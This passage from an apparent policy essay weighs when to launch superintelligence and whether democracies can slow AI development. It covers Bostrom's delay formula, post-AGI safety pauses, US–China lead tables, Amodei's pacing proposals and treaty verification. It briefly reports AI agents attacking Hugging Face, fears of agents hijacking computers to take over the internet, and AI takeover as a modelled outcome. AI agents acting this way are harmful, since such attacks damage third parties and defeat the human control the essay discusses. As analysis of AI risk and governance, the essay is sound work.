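If the background risk were 1% a year, the best wait would be about eight years, and the launch risk would still be nearly 9%. A government that cared mainly about its own survival might use this higher background risk, because a war or revolution could destroy it without killing everyone. It would then launch much sooner than would be best for humanity.

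### How much does time itself matter?

Binder's model counts only the chance of a good outcome, so reaching it a century late doesn't in itself make it worse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended a similar priority in *Astronomical Waste*, first published in 2003. The longer humanity takes to settle space, the fewer people will ever live there. Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should still put safety ahead of speed, because the future could be extremely long. If it lasted a billion years, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of it, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years.

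This argument depends on the danger eventually falling. Harris's *Summary* of a paper by David Thorstad explains that if existential risk is severe, reducing it is important but not overwhelmingly so. Suppose humanity faced a 20% chance of extinction every century, forever. It could expect to last only about 500 years, so cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about five years. But if superintelligence made the world permanently safe, the future after it could still be very long.

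MacAskill and Taylor also don't count delay itself as a loss. In their estimate, a later AGI is worse only if it makes a near-best future less likely.

### Counting the people alive now

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom asks instead what timing would be best for people who already exist, leaving out future generations. He compares AI to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

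Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average life if the risk of killing everyone were below about 97%, since even a 3% chance of 1,400 more years gives an average of 42.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When people can also wait, the relevant cost is the chance of dying during the wait, about 2.5% a year. Bostrom gives a formula for the best delay:

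t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching today, and r is the continuous rate at which safety work lowers that risk. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. The table applies the formula to several cases.

| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
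|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The long delays are in the rows where launching is very dangerous. Even there, very fast safety progress shortens the wait because the work is soon done, and very slow progress can make waiting pointless because people would die before the launch became much safer.

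Bostrom also finds that caring less about the distant future generally favours a later launch, as does reluctance to gamble with one's life. A better quality of life after AGI favours an earlier launch. So does giving extra weight to people who are old, ill or poor, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. None of these considerations overturns his finding that long delays are best only in a fairly narrow range of cases.

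Such large risks are acceptable in Bostrom's calculations mostly because he leaves out future generations. He acknowledges that people alive now may also care about what happens to humanity after them, but his calculations don't include that. He presents the paper as one perspective among several and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. His figures for acceptable risk therefore shouldn't be used to compare long-run futures, but his account of when safety improves fastest could be.

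### Why safety may improve fastest just after AGI

Bostrom divides the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have an AGI they could deploy. Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between that point and large-scale deployment.

During Phase 1, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will work on AGI. In Phase 2, they can examine the real system, run it under tight restrictions, look for ways it fails, and use it to help with safety work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall".

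He expects very rapid progress for the first few weeks or months, then fast progress for about another year. As researchers run out of easy improvements, he expects progress to return to roughly its Phase 1 pace for several years and then become very slow. These are assumptions, since nobody has yet had an AGI to study.

Bostrom calculates the best pause for eight scenarios, in which AGI becomes available immediately or after five, ten or 20 years. For a wide range of risks, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. If decision-makers can also speed up Phase 1, doing so and then pausing is often best, because they reach the period of fast safety progress sooner and fewer people die before the launch.

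Suppose launching AGI on the day it became available would carry a 20% risk. If safety work had been cutting the risk by a tenth each year, an extra year before that day would have lowered it to 18%. If the windfall cut the risk by 60% in the first year afterwards, pausing for that year would lower it to 8%. Both delay the launch by a year, but the pause removes six times as much risk.

The best length for a pause also depends on what researchers find. In another version of the model, they start with no idea whether the launch risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. They run a new test each time they cut the risk by a fifth. Safe systems usually pass and very dangerous ones keep failing, though the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best policy is to launch early after good results and wait longer after bad ones, which a date fixed in advance would not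 allow. This works only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

State risk may also change during the pause. Systems close to AGI could help people make biological weapons or provoke a war, which would make a long pause more dangerous. If medicine greatly slowed ageing before AGI was deployed, a longer wait would be less dangerous for people alive today.

### Adding authoritarian catch-up

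Bostrom does not model which state controls AI, so a successful launch counts as equally good in his calculations whether the United States or China carries it out. He notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but treats that question as outside the paper's scope.

Now suppose, in the same example, that each year of delay lowers the value of a successful launch by 3% because authoritarian states gain ground. The table counts only safer AI as preparation, and the drops in risk in later years are also invented.

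| Extra year of waiting | Launch risk | Gain in chance of a good launch | Net change after catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before AGI is available | 20% to 18% | 2.5% | −0.6% |
| First year after | 20% to 8% | 15% | +12% |
| Second year after | 8% to 5% | 3.3% | +0.2% |
| Third year after | 5% to 4.5% | 0.5% | −2.5% |

With these numbers, an extra year does slight harm if it comes before AGI but much good if it comes just afterwards. The catch-up does the same harm in both cases, but the later year improves safety much more.

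The 3% is realistic only while the country that pauses stays ahead. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, and Bostrom puts the leading developer's lead at a few months. If an American company stopped for a year and a Chinese company seven months behind did not, the Chinese company would catch up after seven months and could spend the other five moving ahead. The first weeks or months of Bostrom's windfall might fit within the current lag, but the following year of fast progress would not.

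Falling behind at that point could also be harder to reverse. A company that loses its lead several years before AGI has time to regain it, but if a rival starts a fast takeoff first, the rival's AI may soon improve too quickly for anyone to catch up. The rival may also launch without using the safety windfall, in which case the pause would not have made that launch any safer.

A pause can be worthwhile even if it puts some of a country's lead at risk. Suppose the future is worth 100 if open societies lead, 50 if an authoritarian state does, and 0 if AI takes over. Without a pause, open societies have a 90% chance of leading, and the risk of AI takeover is 20% whoever leads. A one-year pause cuts that risk to 8% if open societies stay ahead, but leaves it at 20% if an authoritarian rival overtakes them. The pause is then worthwhile if open societies keep at least a 69% chance of leading.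 If an authoritarian lead would make the future worthless, they would need at least a 78% chance.

A long delay before AGI may therefore use up the lead a country would need to pause at the end. In MacAskill and Taylor's 2045 scenario, the United States and China are about equally likely to be ahead. Neither could then count on being able to pause for even a few months unless the other did too.

### Would institutions improve as quickly as AI safety?

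Bostrom's windfall is about making the AI itself safer. The trade-off between preparation and authoritarian influence also depends on whether governments can prevent coups, whether public debate stays healthy and whether people avoid locking in bad values. Studying a finished AGI would help with some of this, because inspectors could check it for hidden loyalties and officials could see what it can do instead of arguing about forecasts.

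A pause would also give institutions time to use human-level AI before superintelligence arrives, even if the takeoff that followed was fast. But a pause of only a few months would leave officials little time to act on the AI's advice.

The value of a pause depends just as much on who can use the AI during it. If only a few executives or officials have access, a longer pause gives them more time to plan a coup. Wider access would reduce that danger, but each additional user makes it more likely that a rival will steal the AI.

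Slow institutions need most of their time before AGI. If a government began drafting an AI law on the day AGI became available, and took as long as New York or the EU did with theirs, the law would not yet be in effect when a seven-month pause ended. If the law had already passed, regulators could spend those seven months applying it to the finished system.

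## Can democracies choose to slow down without losing ground?

How much a slowdown helps depends on whether one company or country slows down alone, the democracies slow down together, or all the major powers do. In each case, society gains time to prepare only if the slowdown delays when the first developer anywhere automates AI R&D. The effect on the authoritarian share depends mainly on how far ahead the democracies still are at that point.

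### When one company slows down alone

Anthropic is trying to slow down without losing ground. It has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It also bars each new frontier model from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports.

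Neither measure causes much delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model. The postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would delay full automation of AI R&D by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the takeoff.

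Competitors further limit how much time one company can gain by pausing. If the leading company would automate AI R&D in 24 months and its closest rival in 26, a pause by the leader gives the world at most two extra months, however long it lasts. The authoritarian share hardly changes either, because the other American companies keep most of the country's lead.

A company can still set an example. After Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI promised to do the same. But hosting evaluators slows a company down much less than postponing training does, so competitors may be less willing to copy the postponement.

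A country that slows down alone risks losing its lead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a constant times its rival's. By this formula, a country that pauses while its rival keeps going always becomes less secure. But the formula includes only relative capability, and a country that also fears losing control of its AI might still be better off pausing.

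### Amodei's three steps

The dispute of autumn 2026 began on 12 September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower AI progress. He did so because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of badly behaved agents could do. He feared that within six to 12 months, a similar group could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

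His first step is for every frontier company to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments might have to exempt them from competition law to allow this, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. In the third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while allowing for possible cheating.

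Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make AI safer. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time.

He also accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. If American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects could overtake them (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). He therefore wants to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" (quoted in TechRadar, *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*).

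According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei's second essay says American companies' models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Even if the lead were a full 12 months, a one-year delay that China didn't match would erase it, and a two-year delay would put China well ahead.

Amodei hopes to widen the lead with stricter chip controls, action against smuggling, and better protection against model theft. He thinks this could work over the next three to five years, but he expects the danger to become severe within about a year. The slowdown would therefore have to begin before the lead had grown enough to allow it.

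### A six-month slowdown with a 12-month lead

Suppose that without a slowdown, the first American company would automate AI R&D in month 24 and the first Chinese company in month 36. The table shows how different slowdowns would change this.

| What happens | First US company | First Chinese company | Preparation time gained | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | Month 24 | Month 36 | None | 12 months |
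| Only the leading US company slows, by six months, and a US rival is two months behind it | Month 26 | Month 36 | 2 months | 10 months |
| All US companies slow by six months, but China doesn't | Month 30 | Month 36 | 6 months | 6 months |
| The same, but China slows by three months because it has less to copy | Month 30 | Month 39 | 6 months | 9 months |
| Both countries slow by six months | Month 30 | Month 42 | 6 months | 12 months |
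| All US companies slow by 18 months, but China doesn't | Month 42 | Month 36 | 12 months | China leads by 6 months |

When all American companies slow by six months, society gains six months of preparation whether or not China slows too. China's choice affects only how much of the lead is left. But once the slowdown is longer than the lead, China's choice also limits the preparation time. In the last row, American companies slow by 18 months, but society gains only 12 months of preparation.

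The real lead may be shorter. If it is seven months, about the average lag between models, a six-month slowdown would leave only one month for a pause after automation.

*America First* suggests, while calling it speculation, that slower American releases would also slow China if Chinese companies learn a great deal from publicly available American models. The row in which China has less to copy follows this suggestion. The paper also suggests that American companies could release new abilities more slowly without slowing their internal work as much. That might protect their lead, but it would give society little extra time, because the danger also comes from models that companies use internally.

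An agreement among all the major powers could preserve the lead for longer, but perhaps not forever. If it limited only AI research, China could keep improving its chip factories and expanding its industry. A six-month agreement would hardly affect the balance of power, but a 15-year one could give China time to overcome its lithography bottleneck.

### Does a larger lead make caution affordable?

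Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States could use part of a comfortable lead to work on safety during an intelligence explosion, but would have little time to spare if China were close behind. He also expected China to accept a deal once it was clear that the United States would win.

Anthropic makes a similar case for a large lead in a paper that describes two scenarios for AI leadership in 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead because the United States has tightened chip controls and made it harder for Chinese companies to distil American models. In the other, the United States has failed to do so, and China is close to the frontier. According to The Decoder, the paper cites an estimate that Huawei's output of computing power will be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

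The 4% matches the 25-fold advantage in Epoch AI's figures, and a fall to 2% would double it. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that doubling would add about five months to the lead. The real gain would probably be smaller, because Chinese models have trailed by much less than the gap in compute would suggest.

A national lead also doesn't help a company whose closest American rival is only two months behind. Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge of the most advanced work, which would reduce this competition but could make it easier for a few people to seize power. Amodei instead wants the companies to coordinate.

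In April 2026, Grace asked in *An easy coordination problem?* why coordinating a slowdown should be so hard when the heads of several leading AI companies all say that AI is dangerous. In September, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's proposal within 48 hours. But none of them named a rate of progress they would accept, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express.

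A large lead could also provoke a war. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) warns that if America gained an overwhelming lead, China might act against Taiwan or American AI projects while it still could. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes this pattern in war games, where even strong safety efforts often failed because countries that were behind started a conflict. Real governments may be more careful, since players in a game risk nothing by starting a war. But the added risk of war still counts against seeking a larger lead to gain time for safety.

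### What safety rules would cost

The blogger Scott Alexander considered more modest measures in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose the Race with China* (2025). He put America's compute advantage over China at roughly tenfold and estimated that the safety rules then under discussion would reduce it by only a percent or two, to about 9.8 or 9.9 times China's compute.

An estimate of a tenfold American advantage now looks too high for installed chips, where the lead is about sevenfold, and too low for new ones, since Nvidia makes 25 times as much compute as Huawei. But the size of the lead hardly affects Alexander's conclusion. If training compute grows fivefold a year, losing 2% of it sets a country back less than five days, whether that country starts seven or 25 times ahead.

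Chip exports make a much bigger difference. If all the chips American officials approved for China by May 2026 had arrived, Nvidia's advantage over Huawei's chips and the imported ones combined would have fallen to about 13-fold.

Alexander's estimate doesn't apply to rules that make companies wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposes that a much more capable model should not help improve future ones for its first 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI R&D by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

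A two-month delay would use up more than a quarter of a seven-month US lead if China didn't wait too. It would set the United States back about as much as losing nearly a quarter of its training compute. Testing and disclosure rules require little sacrifice, largely because they hardly slow anyone down, but rules that give society more time have to use up some of the lead.

### The reaction in Washington and Beijing

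Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's first essay was published. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no details, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) takes his side.

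Trump's argument works best against a slowdown longer than the lead. In the example above, the United States would still be six months ahead after a six-month slowdown. A six-month lead may be much less secure than a 12-month one, but winning helps only if the winner can control its AI, and a slowdown is meant to make that more likely.

The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, argues that the leading companies need no permission to slow down, and that legal liability already gives them a reason to prevent accidents. The New Indian Express replies that courts award damages only after harm is done, and that nobody can insure against a catastrophe. The victims of the Hugging Face attack also could not punish OpenAI for the failure by leaving, because they were not its customers.

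Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering. The *Global Times*, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China’s AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Beijing has some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei combines his offer to cooperate with measures meant to keep China behind.

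### Critics who want a longer slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and believes developers can make it safe.

Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI R&D as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing and try to slow China down.

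The two men therefore disagree mainly about how long it takes to make AI safe. A somewhat larger lead could provide enough time if it takes a year, but only a slowdown that includes China could if it takes ten. If negotiations fail under Lifland's plan, the months spent pausing would reduce the American lead.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects to Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry and setting an example. He thinks the company's safety standards are still "woefully inadequate" and that its success pushes competitors to race towards superintelligence too.

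At least one of these critics' proposals does not depend on China agreeing first. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would be valuable by itself, but recommends moving to an international one as early as possible.

### How a pause can backfire

In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom lists ways a pause could do harm. AI work could move to less cooperative states, or governments and companies could continue it in secret. The organisation that enforces the pause could also become authoritarian.

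Researchers and investors can move abroad quickly, but data centres can't. The United States could also refuse to sell advanced chips to a country that welcomed companies trying to avoid the limits. This would work better against a Gulf state than against China, and would become less effective as China made more of its own chips.

A secret programme would let the cheater gain on everyone who kept to the agreement. It would also deprive society of the warning that public releases provide, and could give a few people exclusive access to the best AI. A ban on releasing new models that let companies continue internal research would create some of the same dangers legally.

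Enforcing a slowdown could become more intrusive over time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, which could require searches of ordinary businesses and universities. Otherwise, governments would have to stop researchers from finding better methods, which would mean controlling what scientists study and publish.

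Even a milder plan gives officials a lot of power. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not the officials who could shut it down. Courts, publicly known limits and a fixed end date would reduce this danger, but cheaters would then know how long to wait.

### Could governments verify a halt?

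PauseAI, a campaign group, wants a treaty that halts training of the most powerful AI until developers can show that it is safe. It argues that governments could enforce the treaty through the chip supply chain, because few companies make advanced chips or the machines that produce them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believes that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone. Its detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates the original GPT-4 used. Countries would have to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips at a monitored site. The agreement would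 also restrict research that could make these limits useless.

The limit of 16 chips fits the limit on training. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to complete 10²⁴ calculations, while 10,000 would need about three days. A site with 10,000 chips would also be much harder to hide, because it would use as much electricity as more than 10,000 American homes.

Governments would first have to find the chips that already exist. Even by Epoch AI's lowest estimate, the compute smuggled into China would be enough for 29 secret sites of 10,000 chips each.

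Limiting how fast AI improves itself would be harder still. Amodei compares such a limit to SALT, the American and Soviet talks on limiting nuclear missiles. But The New Indian Express points out that satellites can count missiles, while no one can tell from outside a data centre whether its AI is training a successor or answering users' questions. The nuclear test ban of 1963 left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. An AI treaty could likewise limit only what inspectors can measure, such as the number of chips at a site, or it could let them inspect the software.

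According to Kumari, Amodei thinks any agreement needs strong verification, or must be narrow enough that cheating would not give one side a decisive military advantage. He would start with bans on dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Common tests for acute risks and a global standards body could follow, and then a limit on how fast AI improves itself. He considers a broad agreement to slow or pause development much less likely.

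### Would China want to slow down?

Advocates of a treaty, including Toby Ord in a 2026 interview, argue that China has its own reasons to want a halt. The Communist Party would lose power in an AI takeover just as elected governments would. China is also behind, so a halt would stop the leader from pulling further ahead. The forum post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* compares this with the SALT arms talks. The Soviet Union was slightly behind in delivery systems when the talks began, and it preferred a freeze with a small American lead to a race it might lose badly.

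A simple example shows when two countries would keep to such a deal. Suppose each values winning at 100, coming second at 40 and an AI takeover at 0. Barring a takeover, each has an equal chance of winning if both race or both slow down, but if only one races, it wins. The risk of takeover is 8% if both slow down. The table shows each country's average result for two possible levels of takeover risk if one or both race.

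| Risk of takeover if anyone races | Both slow down | Racing while the other slows | Slowing while the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64 | 80 | 32 | 56 |
| 50% | 64 | 50 | 20 | 35 |

At a 20% risk, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both would still prefer a deal that neither could break, since each would get 64 from the deal and 56 if both raced. At a 50% risk, each would rather slow down if it trusts the other to do the same. But if it expects the other to race, it will race too, so verification still matters.

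The change happens at a risk of about 36%. If coming second were worth 70 instead of 40, it would happen at about 22%. A promise to respect the loser's territory and share the benefits of AI could therefore make a slowdown acceptable to countries that see the danger as moderate.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models these choices more fully, including how far ahead the leader is and how uncertain the technology is. Besides outcomes like those in the table, it finds one in which the leader pauses while the follower races to close the gap. The New Indian Express argues that Amodei's plan assumes this outcome and responds by restricting China's access to chips. In the model, however, the follower stops racing when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful.

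### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Contacts between the US and Chinese governments have increased, but neither has agreed to slow down. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a new dialogue on AI, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the reporting channel but also wants the United States to keep its export controls.

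In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made no commitment to slow down. He had earlier said that if China took the lead in AI, "nothing else would matter". A government that believes this will find it hard to accept any agreement that risks its lead.

The two countries also reportedly reached an understanding in Shenzhen on human control of military decisions. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such agreements could make an accidental war less likely, but they limit only how armies use AI and don't restrict how fast companies develop it.

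The reporting channel could better support a future slowdown if both governments used it candidly. An account of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, with enough technical detail for Chinese researchers to test similar systems, might persuade Beijing that the danger is real. It would be more convincing without a demand that China accept a permanent American lead.
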